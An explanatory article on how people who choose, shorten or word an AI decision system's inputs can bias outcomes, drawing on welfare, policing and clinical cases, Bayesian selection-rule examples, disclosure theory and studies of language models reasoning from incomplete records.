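# Human mediation of inputs to AI decision systems: selection bias, compression loss and responsibility

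## How a person comes between the facts and an AI's decision

Human mediation of inputs is the part people play in deciding what information an AI system receives about a case. Benefit offices, courts, hospitals and police forces use such systems to score cases, sort them or propose a decision. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, while staff make the decisions, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These systems usually cannot investigate a case themselves, so they depend on what people give them, such as answers on a form, a page of notes, a bundle of documents or a typed question.

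The *mediator* is the person who chooses, shortens or words the material an AI system receives. A mediator can change the outcome of a case even when the software works as its developer intended, so inspecting the software alone may not reveal the mediator's influence.

### From the event to the decision

A case begins with an event, such as a woman losing nearly half her working hours or a man threatening his former partner. The event leaves traces in the *source record*, which is everything about the case that the mediator had or could have obtained. The mediator uses this record to make the *input*, the material that the AI system receives. The system turns the input into an output (a score, a category, a draft ruling), and a person or a fixed rule turns the output into the final decision.

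Spain's VioGén system has all of these links. Police have used it since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner again after she has reported him. *The relevance of the data collection process in the VioGén system* (Farías Pereira, 2024) traces how information moves through it. An officer fills in a questionnaire using the woman's statement, witness accounts and police records. The system then returns one of five risk levels, each with its own protective measures.

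Errors can arise before anyone enters data into a system. Many women report straight after an attack, in shock, and cannot recall earlier assaults precisely. In a small sample of 31 women interviewed for Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, over 80% described problems with the Viogén questionnaire. Records from calmer settings also have gaps. In *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025), all seven interviewees found administrative data useful for understanding a client's circumstances but thought that bias and variability limited it.

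The mediator then has to find what matters in the record. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reviews social-work research reporting that caseworkers often struggle to do this in dense case notes. Next, the mediator writes the input. Eticas Foundation points out that VioGén's design assumes officers "objectively" turn a woman's statement into yes-or-no answers. Farías Pereira warns that if the woman's account has gaps, the system may treat missing information as a sign of low risk, or the officer may fill the gap from a personal impression of her. This argument is based on the design of the procedure and the audit's interviews, and does not include a count of how often either happens.

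Software can also distort what the mediator wrote. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used an algorithm to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigation, partly based on caseworkers' general observations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes how any comment became a 1 and an empty field became a 0. "Shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as the opposite comment. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed the algorithm.

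In the last step, a person turns the system's output into a decision. VioGén lets officers raise the risk level but never lower it, and in 95% of cases they confirm it. The BBC article *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes one case. In January 2025 a woman named Lina answered the questionnaire and the system returned "medium", which meant a police follow-up within 30 days, whereas "high" would have meant one within a week. A court separately refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her ex-partner. The BBC's account does not establish whether the answers, the scoring or the court's judgment was at fault. Another judge in the same city described the score as only one of several factors.

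In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) map decision processes as networks of places that hold information and channels that transform it. They warn against inferring the quality of a whole process from a measurement of one component. A high accuracy figure for a model therefore doesn't show that the the process using it works well. The model may be right about 95 of every 100 complete files, but the office that uses it may rarely send it a complete file.

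### A hardship grant

An invented case makes the links easier to keep apart. Suppose a city runs a hardship fund that pays €600 to any resident who cannot meet an essential bill, due within the next month, out of income or savings. Rosa Lind applies. Her caseworker holds:

- payslips on which her weekly hours fall from 36 to 20 in March
- a bank statement with a deposit of €900 on 4 May
- a letter in which her sister calls the €900 a loan, repayable by September
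- her landlord's notice of two months' rent arrears
- an interview note in which Lind mentions that she may get more hours in the autumn.

The caseworker writes a one-page note, and an AI system works from that page alone. The city is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, rather than the developer that built it.

The system is a *language model*, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next and produces its answers by repeating that prediction. "Decides" is therefore shorthand. *Judge AI* (2026), an experiment with language models in the role of judges, makes the same caveat but still uses the ordinary word because avoiding it makes for stilted prose. The *prompt* is the text given to the model, which here consists of the fund's rules, a standing instruction from the city, and the caseworker's page. Models accept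 only a limited amount of text at once. In *Judge AI*, the trial judgment and the precedent case exceeded the limit of the 2024 model under test, so the researchers first had a language model summarise them. Later models accept much longer documents, but a deployer may still prefer a short file.

For Lind, the model estimates the probability that she meets the test, as a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.60 or higher, the city pays once an officer has signed. A *risk score* is the same kind of number, but it estimates the probability of an event that someone wants to prevent. Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model file and found that the model turned 315 inputs into a probability of fraud. Officials ranked every recipient by that probability and referred the top tenth for investigation.

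A *prior* probability is how likely something is before a given piece of evidence comes in, and a *posterior* probability is how likely it is afterwards. Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants meet the test, and that 30 of those 40 have an arrears notice, as do 15 of the other 60. Before anyone opens Lind's file, her prior probability of meeting the test is 0.40. Her file contains a notice, and 30 of the 45 applicants with one meet the test, so her posterior probability is 30/45, or about 0.67. On these figures, the notice changes the decision from refusal to payment. A language model may not do this calculation internally, but its output can be checked against it. The calculation also assumes that the notice was included in the input for reasons unrelated to the result somebody wanted. If that assumption is false, the conclusion can suffer from selection bias.

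### Four things a mediator can do to the file

A mediator can select, compress, frame or falsify. Each shows up in what the caseworker writes about the €900.

| Operation | What the caseworker does | What the AI system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Leaves out the sister's letter | "Deposit of €900 on 4 May." |
| Compress | Condenses the statement and the letter into a phrase | "Some recent financial help from family." |
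| Frame | Keeps the facts, changes wording and attribution | "Applicant claims that the €900 she received on 4 May is a loan, repayable by September. Her sister has written in support." |
| Falsify | States something that the record contradicts | "Wages of €900 received on 4 May." |

Only the last line is untrue. The first is accurate, but a reader would naturally take the money for income. The second leaves out both the amount and the debt, and if either matters to the test, the result is compression loss. The third casts doubt by using "claims" instead of "states". In practice the operations overlap, because shortening a file also means selecting from it.

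The mistake about the deposit has happened in practice. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant checked applicants' bank accounts automatically and counted any deposit as income, even a temporary loan or money received for someone else. The High Court declared the regulations behind those checks invalid in January 2025, and the government appealed. The automated check had no place for a letter explaining a deposit, so the mistake did not come from a caseworker leaving one out. Removing the mediator can remove the only person who might have explained the deposit.

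Sometimes a person falsifies the information an algorithm receives. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a field study at an American agency, examined CANS, a questionnaire about foster children's needs. An algorithm used the answers to recommend services and a type of foster home, and to set the payment to foster parents. Caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to raise low payments or to keep a placement from collapsing, and newcomers learned from experienced colleagues how to do it without arousing suspicion.

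One consultant's case is harder to classify. A child fell into "manic depression" every holiday season, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. CANS covered only the past 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance. The edited scores were false for the past month, but they probably brought the algorithm closer to what the child would soon need. Using the word "falsify" for these edits doesn't settle whether the consultant did something morally wrong.

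### Why the input is already an interpretation

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, give a reason to doubt that a conscientious caseworker could avoid all this by passing on the plain facts. They describe a person and an AI system working on a shared task as two coupled control loops. Each loop has an input function, which builds a picture of the present situation; a reference function, which holds the goals and methods for judging it; and an output function, which acts on the difference between the situation and the goals.

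The machine contributes data to the input function, such as sensor readings, logs and database records. The person contributes information, which is their interpretation of what they saw or heard, because people cannot pass on what they perceived without altering it. In an emergency department, for example, an algorithm may predict from health data what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more. The staff pass on that conclusion rather than the sound of the conversation that led them to it.

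Lind's caseworker is in the same position. "May get more hours in the autumn" is already the caseworker's interpretation of an answer that Lind perhaps gave with a shrug. Scanning the documents instead of describing them would bring the input closer to raw signals, but the caseworker would still have judged which documents were relevant.

Schrills and Franke call an input adequate when the person and machine together have enough sufficiently correct information for the task. They present their model as a conceptual framework and leave its predictive value to later research. The model also separates machine data from human information more cleanly than real databases do. Of Rotterdam's 315 variables, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, including remarks on clothing and make-up, yet the model would class them as machine data because they reached the algorithm as database records.

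### What mediation is not

Human review takes place after an AI system has produced its output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as a person monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The officer who signs off Lind's result is a reviewer. Review is harder to tell apart from mediation when a caseworker sees a score of 0.55, thinks it wrong, rewrites the note and runs the system again. The caseworker's motive is to correct an output, as in review, but rewriting the note is mediation because it changes the outcome through the input. Moon and colleagues cite research in which child-welfare workers did something similar, gaming the inputs to deal with faulty outputs.

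Bias in training data arises before a particular case comes up. Rotterdam's training data contained 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880, and youth raised the risk score more than any other attribute. A caseworker could not have corrected this bias by writing a better note about a young client. But the city retrained the model every year, and caseworkers' assessments were among its variables. A caseworker's remark could therefore shape the model's input about one person this year and, if the city then investigated that person, become part of the training data the next.

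An ordinary data-entry error, such as typing €9,000 for €900, has no purpose and follows no pattern. A single blank field also looks like an oversight, but blanks that fall mostly on one group amount to a *selection rule*, meaning a rule, stated or not, that determines which items from the source record reach the input. For example, Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to receive comments in fields like "attitude". For one profile it tested, the missing comments slightly raised the score.

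### Who the mediators are

Officials such as Lind's caseworker or a Spanish police officer mediate as part of a public duty, usually by filling in a form that somebody else designed. Professionals bring expert knowledge that the form may have no room for. A therapist in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* explained that children often behave worse when therapy starts to work, because they have begun to face the underlying trauma. CANS recorded the worse behaviour but not the reason for it.

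Some of the people who supply an AI's inputs have a stake in its decision. AAA-ICDR (2025), an American arbitration body, offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system reviews the submissions, extracts the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award for review (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). Each side chooses what to submit, but its opponent can supply what it leaves out. A foster parent describing a child's needs to a caseworker also has a stake, but has no opponent. One supervisor spoke of foster parents who expected the same payment for each new child as for the last and pressed caseworkers to score accordingly. The foster parent chooses what to tell the caseworker, the caseworker turns that account into scores, and the algorithm receives only the scores.

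Users who describe their own situation are mediators too. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) proposes that people seeking support from an AI system ask themselves what it needs to know and what they can leave out, partly because the system cannot reliably identify which parts of their experience are relevant. These users know more about their situation than anyone else, but they often have little idea which facts the answer depends on. If Lind typed her own application, she would know that she has to pay back the €900, but she might not think to mention it.

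## Selection bias: how missing information changes a conclusion

A caseworker can change the outcome of Rosa Lind's application without meaning to. They might leave out the letter from Lind's sister because it is in another folder, or because the page is full before they get to it. Mediators who select information on purpose raise further problems.

*Selection bias* is a systematic error that arises when someone draws a conclusion from selected items without accounting for the selection. For example, if a caseworker regularly leaves out letters that explain deposits, applicants consistently look richer than they are. If the caseworker chose documents at random instead, some applicants would look too rich and others too poor, and the errors would roughly cancel over many files.

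### Why the selection rule belongs in the calculation

Lind's posterior probability of 0.67 came from the arrears notice in her file. A full calculation also needs the selection rule that brought the notice into the input:

P(H | s, r) ∝ P(H) × P(s | H, r)

Here H is the hypothesis, such as "Lind meets the test", s is the set of items in the input, and r is the selection rule. The last term is the probability that a mediator following rule r would send exactly these items if H were true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, one calculates the right-hand side for H and for its opposite, then divides each by their sum. The formula assumes that the mediator's choice of rule does not depend on whether H is true.

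Suppose an AI system must judge a claim whose prior probability of being valid is 0.5. The file holds six pieces of evidence. Each independently favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is valid and 0.4 if it is not. The system receives three of them, all favourable.

If the mediator drew three items at random, the chance that all three were favourable would be 0.6³ = 0.216 for a valid claim and 0.4³ = 0.064 for an invalid one. The posterior probability that the claim is valid would be 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 0.77.

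Now suppose the mediator forwards every favourable item in the file. If three items arrive, three of the six were favourable and three were not. There are 20 ways to arrange three favourable items among six, and each has probability 0.6³ × 0.4³ whether or not the claim is valid, so the posterior stays at 0.50.

A mediator whose page has room for only three items might forward favourable ones until the page is full. If three items then arrive, *at least* three of the six were favourable, which is more likely if the claim is valid than if it is not.

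| What the mediator does | Chance of this input if the claim is valid | Chance if it is not | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws three items at random | 0.216 | 0.064 | 0.77 |
| Forwards every favourable item | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.50 |
| Forwards favourable items, up to three | 0.821 | 0.456 | 0.64 |

The input is identical in all three rows. With a payment threshold of 0.60, like the hardship fund's, the city should pay in two of them and refuse in the other. Even a careful reading of the three items will not show which row applies.

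A system with no information about which rule the mediator followed can average over the possible rules. If it assigns the three rules equal prior probability, its posterior is 0.62. This is close to the 0.64 for "up to three" because a mediator following that rule sends three favourable items far more often than mediators following the other two. The result is only as reliable as the prior probabilities assigned to the rules. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update when the selection rule is unknown.

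A receiver can safely ignore how the mediator chose a message exactly when the mediator was equally likely to send it in every situation that the message leaves open. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, discusses this condition, which statisticians call "coarsening at random". The Monty Hall puzzle fails it. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 or door 3, so the chance that he would open door 3 was one half, assuming he has no favourite. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car, although someone who considered only the fact that there is a goat behind door 3 would call them equally likely.

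Grünwald and Halpern trace the problem to statistical work on missing and selectively reported data by Rubin in 1976 and by Dawid and Dickey in 1977. They conclude that the condition holds rather rarely. It does hold automatically when the possible messages do not overlap. For example, if a form makes the caseworker truthfully tick one of "employed", "self-employed" or "not working", and exactly one is true of each applicant, the caseworker has no choice about what to report, whereas a free-text note lets the caseworker choose among many true statements.

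### Where selection rules come from

Few mediators could state the rule they follow, because it grows out of ordinary working habits.

Judgments of relevance are the most common of these. A nurse who checks a patient and finds nothing wrong may write nothing down, and a doctor who sees no need for a blood test doesn't order one. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) lists both among the reasons why hospital data are missing. The resulting gaps can be very large. All 707 patients in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99% had no result for homocysteine, a substance doctors usually measure to examine the health of the heart and blood vessels more closely.

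Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. Suppose the six-item file contains three favourable and three unfavourable items, and a caseworker forms an impression from the first item and then notes down only the items that agree with it. The AI system receives three favourable items if the first was favourable, and three unfavourable items if it was not. A system that treats these items as a random draw will conclude 0.77 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, so its conclusion about the same file depends on which item the caseworker read first.

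Information can also be missing because it is hard to access. When a patient has been treated at several hospitals, one hospital's record can lack critical events, as *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) points out. Using only the cases with plenty of data is also a form of selection, and it can favour sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical health had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1.

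Forms select information by having fields for some facts and not others, and by attaching consequences to what people enter. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals can give patients fluid as either expensive albumin or cheap crystalloids. Patients on albumin are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis, whereas only the most severe cases among patients on crystalloids get one. An analyst who studies only patients with the code will therefore compare albumin patients of mixed severity with very sick crystalloid patients, and will overestimate how well albumin works.

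The "up to three" rule in the table comes from limits on time and space. A one-page limit that looks neutral still leaves the mediator to decide what to include, and the receiver cannot tell whether the page holds everything relevant or the mediator ran out of room.

### When the decision to look is itself evidence

Selection can itself provide information. A doctor who orders a test has usually seen something worrying, so the order is evidence about the patient's condition even before the lab runs the test.

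In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over a year in 2005 and 2006 to try to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the test (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last test of the same kind) predicted survival better than the result did.

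For example, among patients who had a normal white blood cell count but whose doctor had ordered the test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so even a normal result at that hour is a bad sign. Ordering a test can also be associated with *higher* survival, as it was for 22 tests, including some that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

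Analysts who overlook selection bias can mistake hospital practices for facts about the body. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour pattern in critically ill patients' glucose levels that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that the pattern arose at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

A model can gain accuracy by learning from what mediators choose to record, but its predictions then depend on the mediators' habits as well as on the patients, and those habits change. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients on a ward will deteriorate, and that doctors order a certain test for 80 of those 100 and for 180 of the other 900. Of the 260 patients with an order, 80 deteriorate, so a model learns to give anyone with an order a risk of about 31%. If the hospital then starts testing everybody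 on admission, the model gives every patient a risk of 31%, although the patients are no sicker than before and their average risk is still 10%. In the formula, the model learned P(s | H, r) under the old r and still uses it under the new one.

*Comparing methods for handling missing data* warns that models using the absence of a measurement as a predictor rely on a stable recording process, so a change in clinical practice or policy can break the link between the absence and the outcome. It adds that clinicians may adapt their decisions to the model. Similarly, a caseworker who learns that an algorithm counts comments, as Rotterdam's did, has a reason to comment differently.

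The mediator's habits are hard to separate from the biology in clinical data. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove that if doctors order a test partly because of what they expect it to show, nobody can recover from the records alone what the untested patients' results would have looked like. Deleting the column that lists who got the test doesn't remove the doctors' habits either, because analysts commonly fill the blanks in the results column with a code such as −1, which reveals exactly who went untested.

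Comparing records between hospitals can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Shahin and colleagues construct an example in which the same physical condition leads to the same outcomes at two hospitals, but the hospitals treat different mixes of patients. As a result, patients whose records are indistinguishable to the model have outcome rates that differ by 9.6 percentage points between the hospitals. Someone who saw only the records could easily conclude that the disease behaves differently in the two places. The proofs apply to a defined class of mathematical models. They also show that, under some conditions, staff can avoid the problem by measuring something for every patient, because the data then no longer depend on their decisions about whom to measure.

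### People reason from what they can see

A receiver who knows the selection rule could apply the formula, or at least correct roughly for the selection. Failing to do so is called *selection neglect*. Enke (2020) tested for it in *What You See Is All There Is*, using a task in which participants knew the rule exactly.

A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then chose which other numbers to show based on that guess. If the participant had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added numbers under 100 only if needed to bring the total shown to three. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before starting.

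In one round the first number was 150, and a participant who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, because the computer would otherwise have shown them, so each was 70 on average. The right estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median participant answered 120.

A control group saw the same numbers, with a 70 in place of each hidden one. These participants had no more information than the others, and their median answer was exactly 110. They could evidently do the arithmetic when the missing numbers were displayed.

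Across three versions of the experiment, Enke found that 60% of participants were best described either as reasoning correctly or as ignoring the hidden numbers altogether, so the median of 120 does not mean that everyone corrected halfway. Telling participants the true answer after each round did not reduce the neglect.

People may ignore numbers they know exist because the correction is too difficult or because the hidden numbers never come to mind. Enke's follow-up experiments favour the second explanation. Neglect rose when he made the visible numbers harder to average, without making the hidden ones any harder to infer. It fell by about half when he added a line to the screen reminding participants of the numbers they could not see. A reviewer with forty files to clear is similarly busy with the visible material, though Enke's participants were estimating abstract averages, not judging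 cases.

*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when those others were more sophisticated. If this carries over to mediators, a skilled caseworker who picks the most revealing documents could mislead a naive receiver more than an unskilled one who picks almost at random.

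### Language models and incomplete records

An AI system built around the formula would not make the same mistake. But language models usually get a prompt that doesn't state the selection rule, so they have to infer from the text how complete their information is.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models can tell when a lack of supporting facts justifies a "no". They wrote 2,500 pairs of questions, some about eligibility for grants. Both questions in a pair come with the same facts, none of which supports a "yes". In one version, the list of facts is complete for the purpose of the question, so the right answer is "no". In the other, it is partial, or complete only for something narrower, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, if a phrase appears in none of the titles in a conference's full index, no paper there had it in its title.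 If the same titles are only the top 20 search results, the answer is unknown, because the phrase may appear in a title outside those results.

The distinction matters in Lind's case too. On the earlier figures, an applicant with no arrears notice has a 0.18 probability of meeting the test. If caseworkers forget to attach half of all notices, the probability is 0.32 for an applicant whose *input* has no notice.

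Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. Without special instructions, the models answered "no" 37%, 41% and 76% of the time, respectively, when the right answer was "unknown". They did worst when the text only hinted that a list was partial, for example through the type of source. No model reached 30% accuracy on those questions under any of the main prompts.

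Explaining the rule in the prompt and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped overall. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its false "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. In a benefit office, that would mean fewer wrongful refusals but more applicants waiting while somebody asks for documents the office doesn't need.

The number of items can also affect the conclusion. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models read evidence about two groups and chose between them. When the group with less evidence had the higher rate of positive reports, the models chose it significantly less than half the time in seven of eight settings. When the amounts of evidence were equal, they mostly favoured the group with the higher rate. A mediator who attaches more pages about one side may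 therefore tilt the result, even if the extra pages are no more favourable than the rest.

In these tests, nothing else supplied the missing information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when a record has a gap but the same prompt contains evidence that could fill it. They used *LLM judges*, which are large language models asked to give a verdict on the material they are given. The judge had to check whether an answer cited a technical standard that was still in force on a given date. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited standard and of a newer one. Shah and colleagues had removed sentences stating that one replaced the other, so the judge normally had to infer the replacement.

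Some prompts also contained a line from an amendment record, which lists which standards have replaced others. When the record was correct, the judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and record: "in force" | Texts and record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
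|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. The record only added a line to the input, but the judges relied on that line instead of evidence that most of them could use well without it. The line, "No replacement recorded", was true, yet the judges still missed most of the outdated standards. They made no comment on most of the citations they missed.

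Trusting the record is defensible when nothing in the prompt casts doubt on it, and it also prevented false alarms. Some standards in the test had been updated by a newer one but not replaced. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported 8 of 48 such standards as replaced, and with the record it reported none. After the warning, GPT-5.5 again made its correct catches but also repeated all 8 false alarms, which suggests that it went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two sources case by case.

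Shah and colleagues tested four judges on one collection of standards, and they do not claim to know why the judges behaved this way. They repeated the experiment with a second random set of deletions, half of them the same as in the first, and every judge again made fewer catches. Real records tend to lack recent amendments or those from particular issuers, so their gaps are more likely than these random deletions to follow a selection rule.

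### When nothing is missing

The obvious remedy, sending the AI system the whole source record, shifts the task of picking out what matters from a person to the model.

*WORTH Benchmark* (2026) tested this by giving models two complete detective-like stories with no clues marked. The models tended to select conspicuous, suspicious details and overlook quieter ones that cleared somebody. With only two stories, this is a pilot, but the pattern would harm anyone whose defence depends on an unremarkable detail deep in a long document.

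Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, removed the need to search by using claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset in which human annotators have already collected the evidence for each claim. Xu gave a panel of three models 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, with the evidence for both sides in the prompt. Each model could return one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. By majority vote, the panel still judged 28 of the claims (18.7%) to be supported or refuted.

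One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

A reader could defend that answer, which is the figure's main weakness. Nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of the 28 verdicts may be reasonable. But Xu's instructions strongly favoured the answer he counted as correct. He described in detail when to use "conflicting", forbade the judge to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three worked examples. Xu also tested four other models one at a time with the same instructions, and they returned one-sided verdicts on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. With a neutral list of the four options instead, they did so on 59.3% to 64.4%.

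The models could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly, but their verdicts did not reflect it. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence had two substantial sides. The two models that passed his validity checks on this question answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict.

A complete input is therefore not enough to prevent a one-sided decision. If the hardship fund's model receives both the €900 deposit and the sister's letter, it may still decide as though it had received only one of them. The panel was about as likely to give a one-sided verdict when the dataset's label was "not enough evidence" (6 of 35 claims, or 17%). In those cases a caseworker could look for another document, but that would not help when both sides are already in the prompt.

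## Selecting information to obtain a wanted decision

A mediator who wants a particular outcome can produce it by choosing which genuine documents to send. If Rosa Lind's caseworker wants her to get the €600, they can leave out the bank statement showing the €900 deposit. If the caseworker is under pressure to save the city money, they can send the statement and leave out the sister's letter.

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s. In their theories, a *sender* (here the mediator) knows something and wants a certain decision, and a *receiver* (here the AI system) makes the decision. The theories look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. They assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants and reasons perfectly, so the results show what a mediator could achieve even against an ideal AI system,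 and a real one may be easier to mislead.

### When silence counts against the mediator

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, he does best by telling them the exact number.

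The same thing happens when there are many senders. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and who can choose whether to reveal them. Suppose only those above 3.8 do. The rest then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing their average. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 wants to reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the worst student has a reason to stay silent.

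Unravelling could protect the hardship fund. Suppose the AI system's instructions state that caseworkers always have an applicant's last three bank statements. If a file arrives without them, the system should assume the worst balance for the claim. A caseworker who favours the applicant would then send the statements unless they were as bad as the system assumed.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He says the result requires that the salesman can conceal data but not misreport it, that communication costs nothing, and that the buyer can detect any withholding.

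An AI system will often fail to meet these conditions. It can check whether a compulsory form is missing, but not whether a letter from an applicant's relative has been left out, because there is no standard number of such letters. It may be unable to tell a forged payslip from a real one without access to the employer's records. It also needs information about which decision the mediator wants. A missing bank statement counts against the applicant if the caseworker is trying to help them, but in their favour if the caseworker is looking for a reason to refuse.

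Another difference is that a salesman who keeps quiet loses the sale himself, whereas Lind loses the money if the caseworker keeps quiet. An AI system that treated every gap as bad news would therefore penalize applicants for their caseworkers' omissions, including careless ones, and the caseworkers might have little reason to change.

A limit on space also prevents full disclosure. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, say three items out of six. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the three most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst of those three. The salesman acts much like the caseworker who forwards favourable items until the page is full. A receiver who knows the rule can correct for it, but cannot learn what the other three items show.

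People don't seem to be as suspicious as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple version of the disclosure game. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, while senders earned more when the guesses were high. Senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones. Withholding low numbers raised their earnings because receivers who got no number guessed too high on average.

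The language models that Min and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake and read too much into missing facts. But nobody in those tests stood to gain from the omissions, so the results don't show how a model would interpret facts left out by someone who wants a particular answer.

### When the document may not exist

Unravelling stops early if the receiver can't tell whether the sender is hiding a document or never had one. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. Releasing this kind of information would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In the version of his theory that Smith presents, some managers have no information to release and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then pass for managers with no information.

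For example, suppose half of all benefit applicants have a certain kind of supporting document, whose value to the claim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the AI system receives the document, it rates the claim at that value. If not, it rates the claim at the average value for all files that arrive without one, counting applicants who have no document as 0.5. The caseworker wants the highest possible rating, so they send the document only if its value is greater than T, the rating for a file without one.

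Take 100 applicants. Fifty have no document and an average value of 0.5. Another 50 × T have a document worth less than T, which the caseworker withholds, and these are worth T/2 on average. The average for all files without a document is therefore

(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T)

In equilibrium this average has to equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

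Caseworkers thus withhold about 41% of the documents that exist, even though the AI system correctly accounts for this strategy. Of the files that arrive without a document, about 29% had one that the caseworker withheld. Applicants who never had a document lose out. Their claims are worth 0.5 on average, but the system rates them at 0.41 because it can't distinguish them from applicants whose documents were withheld.

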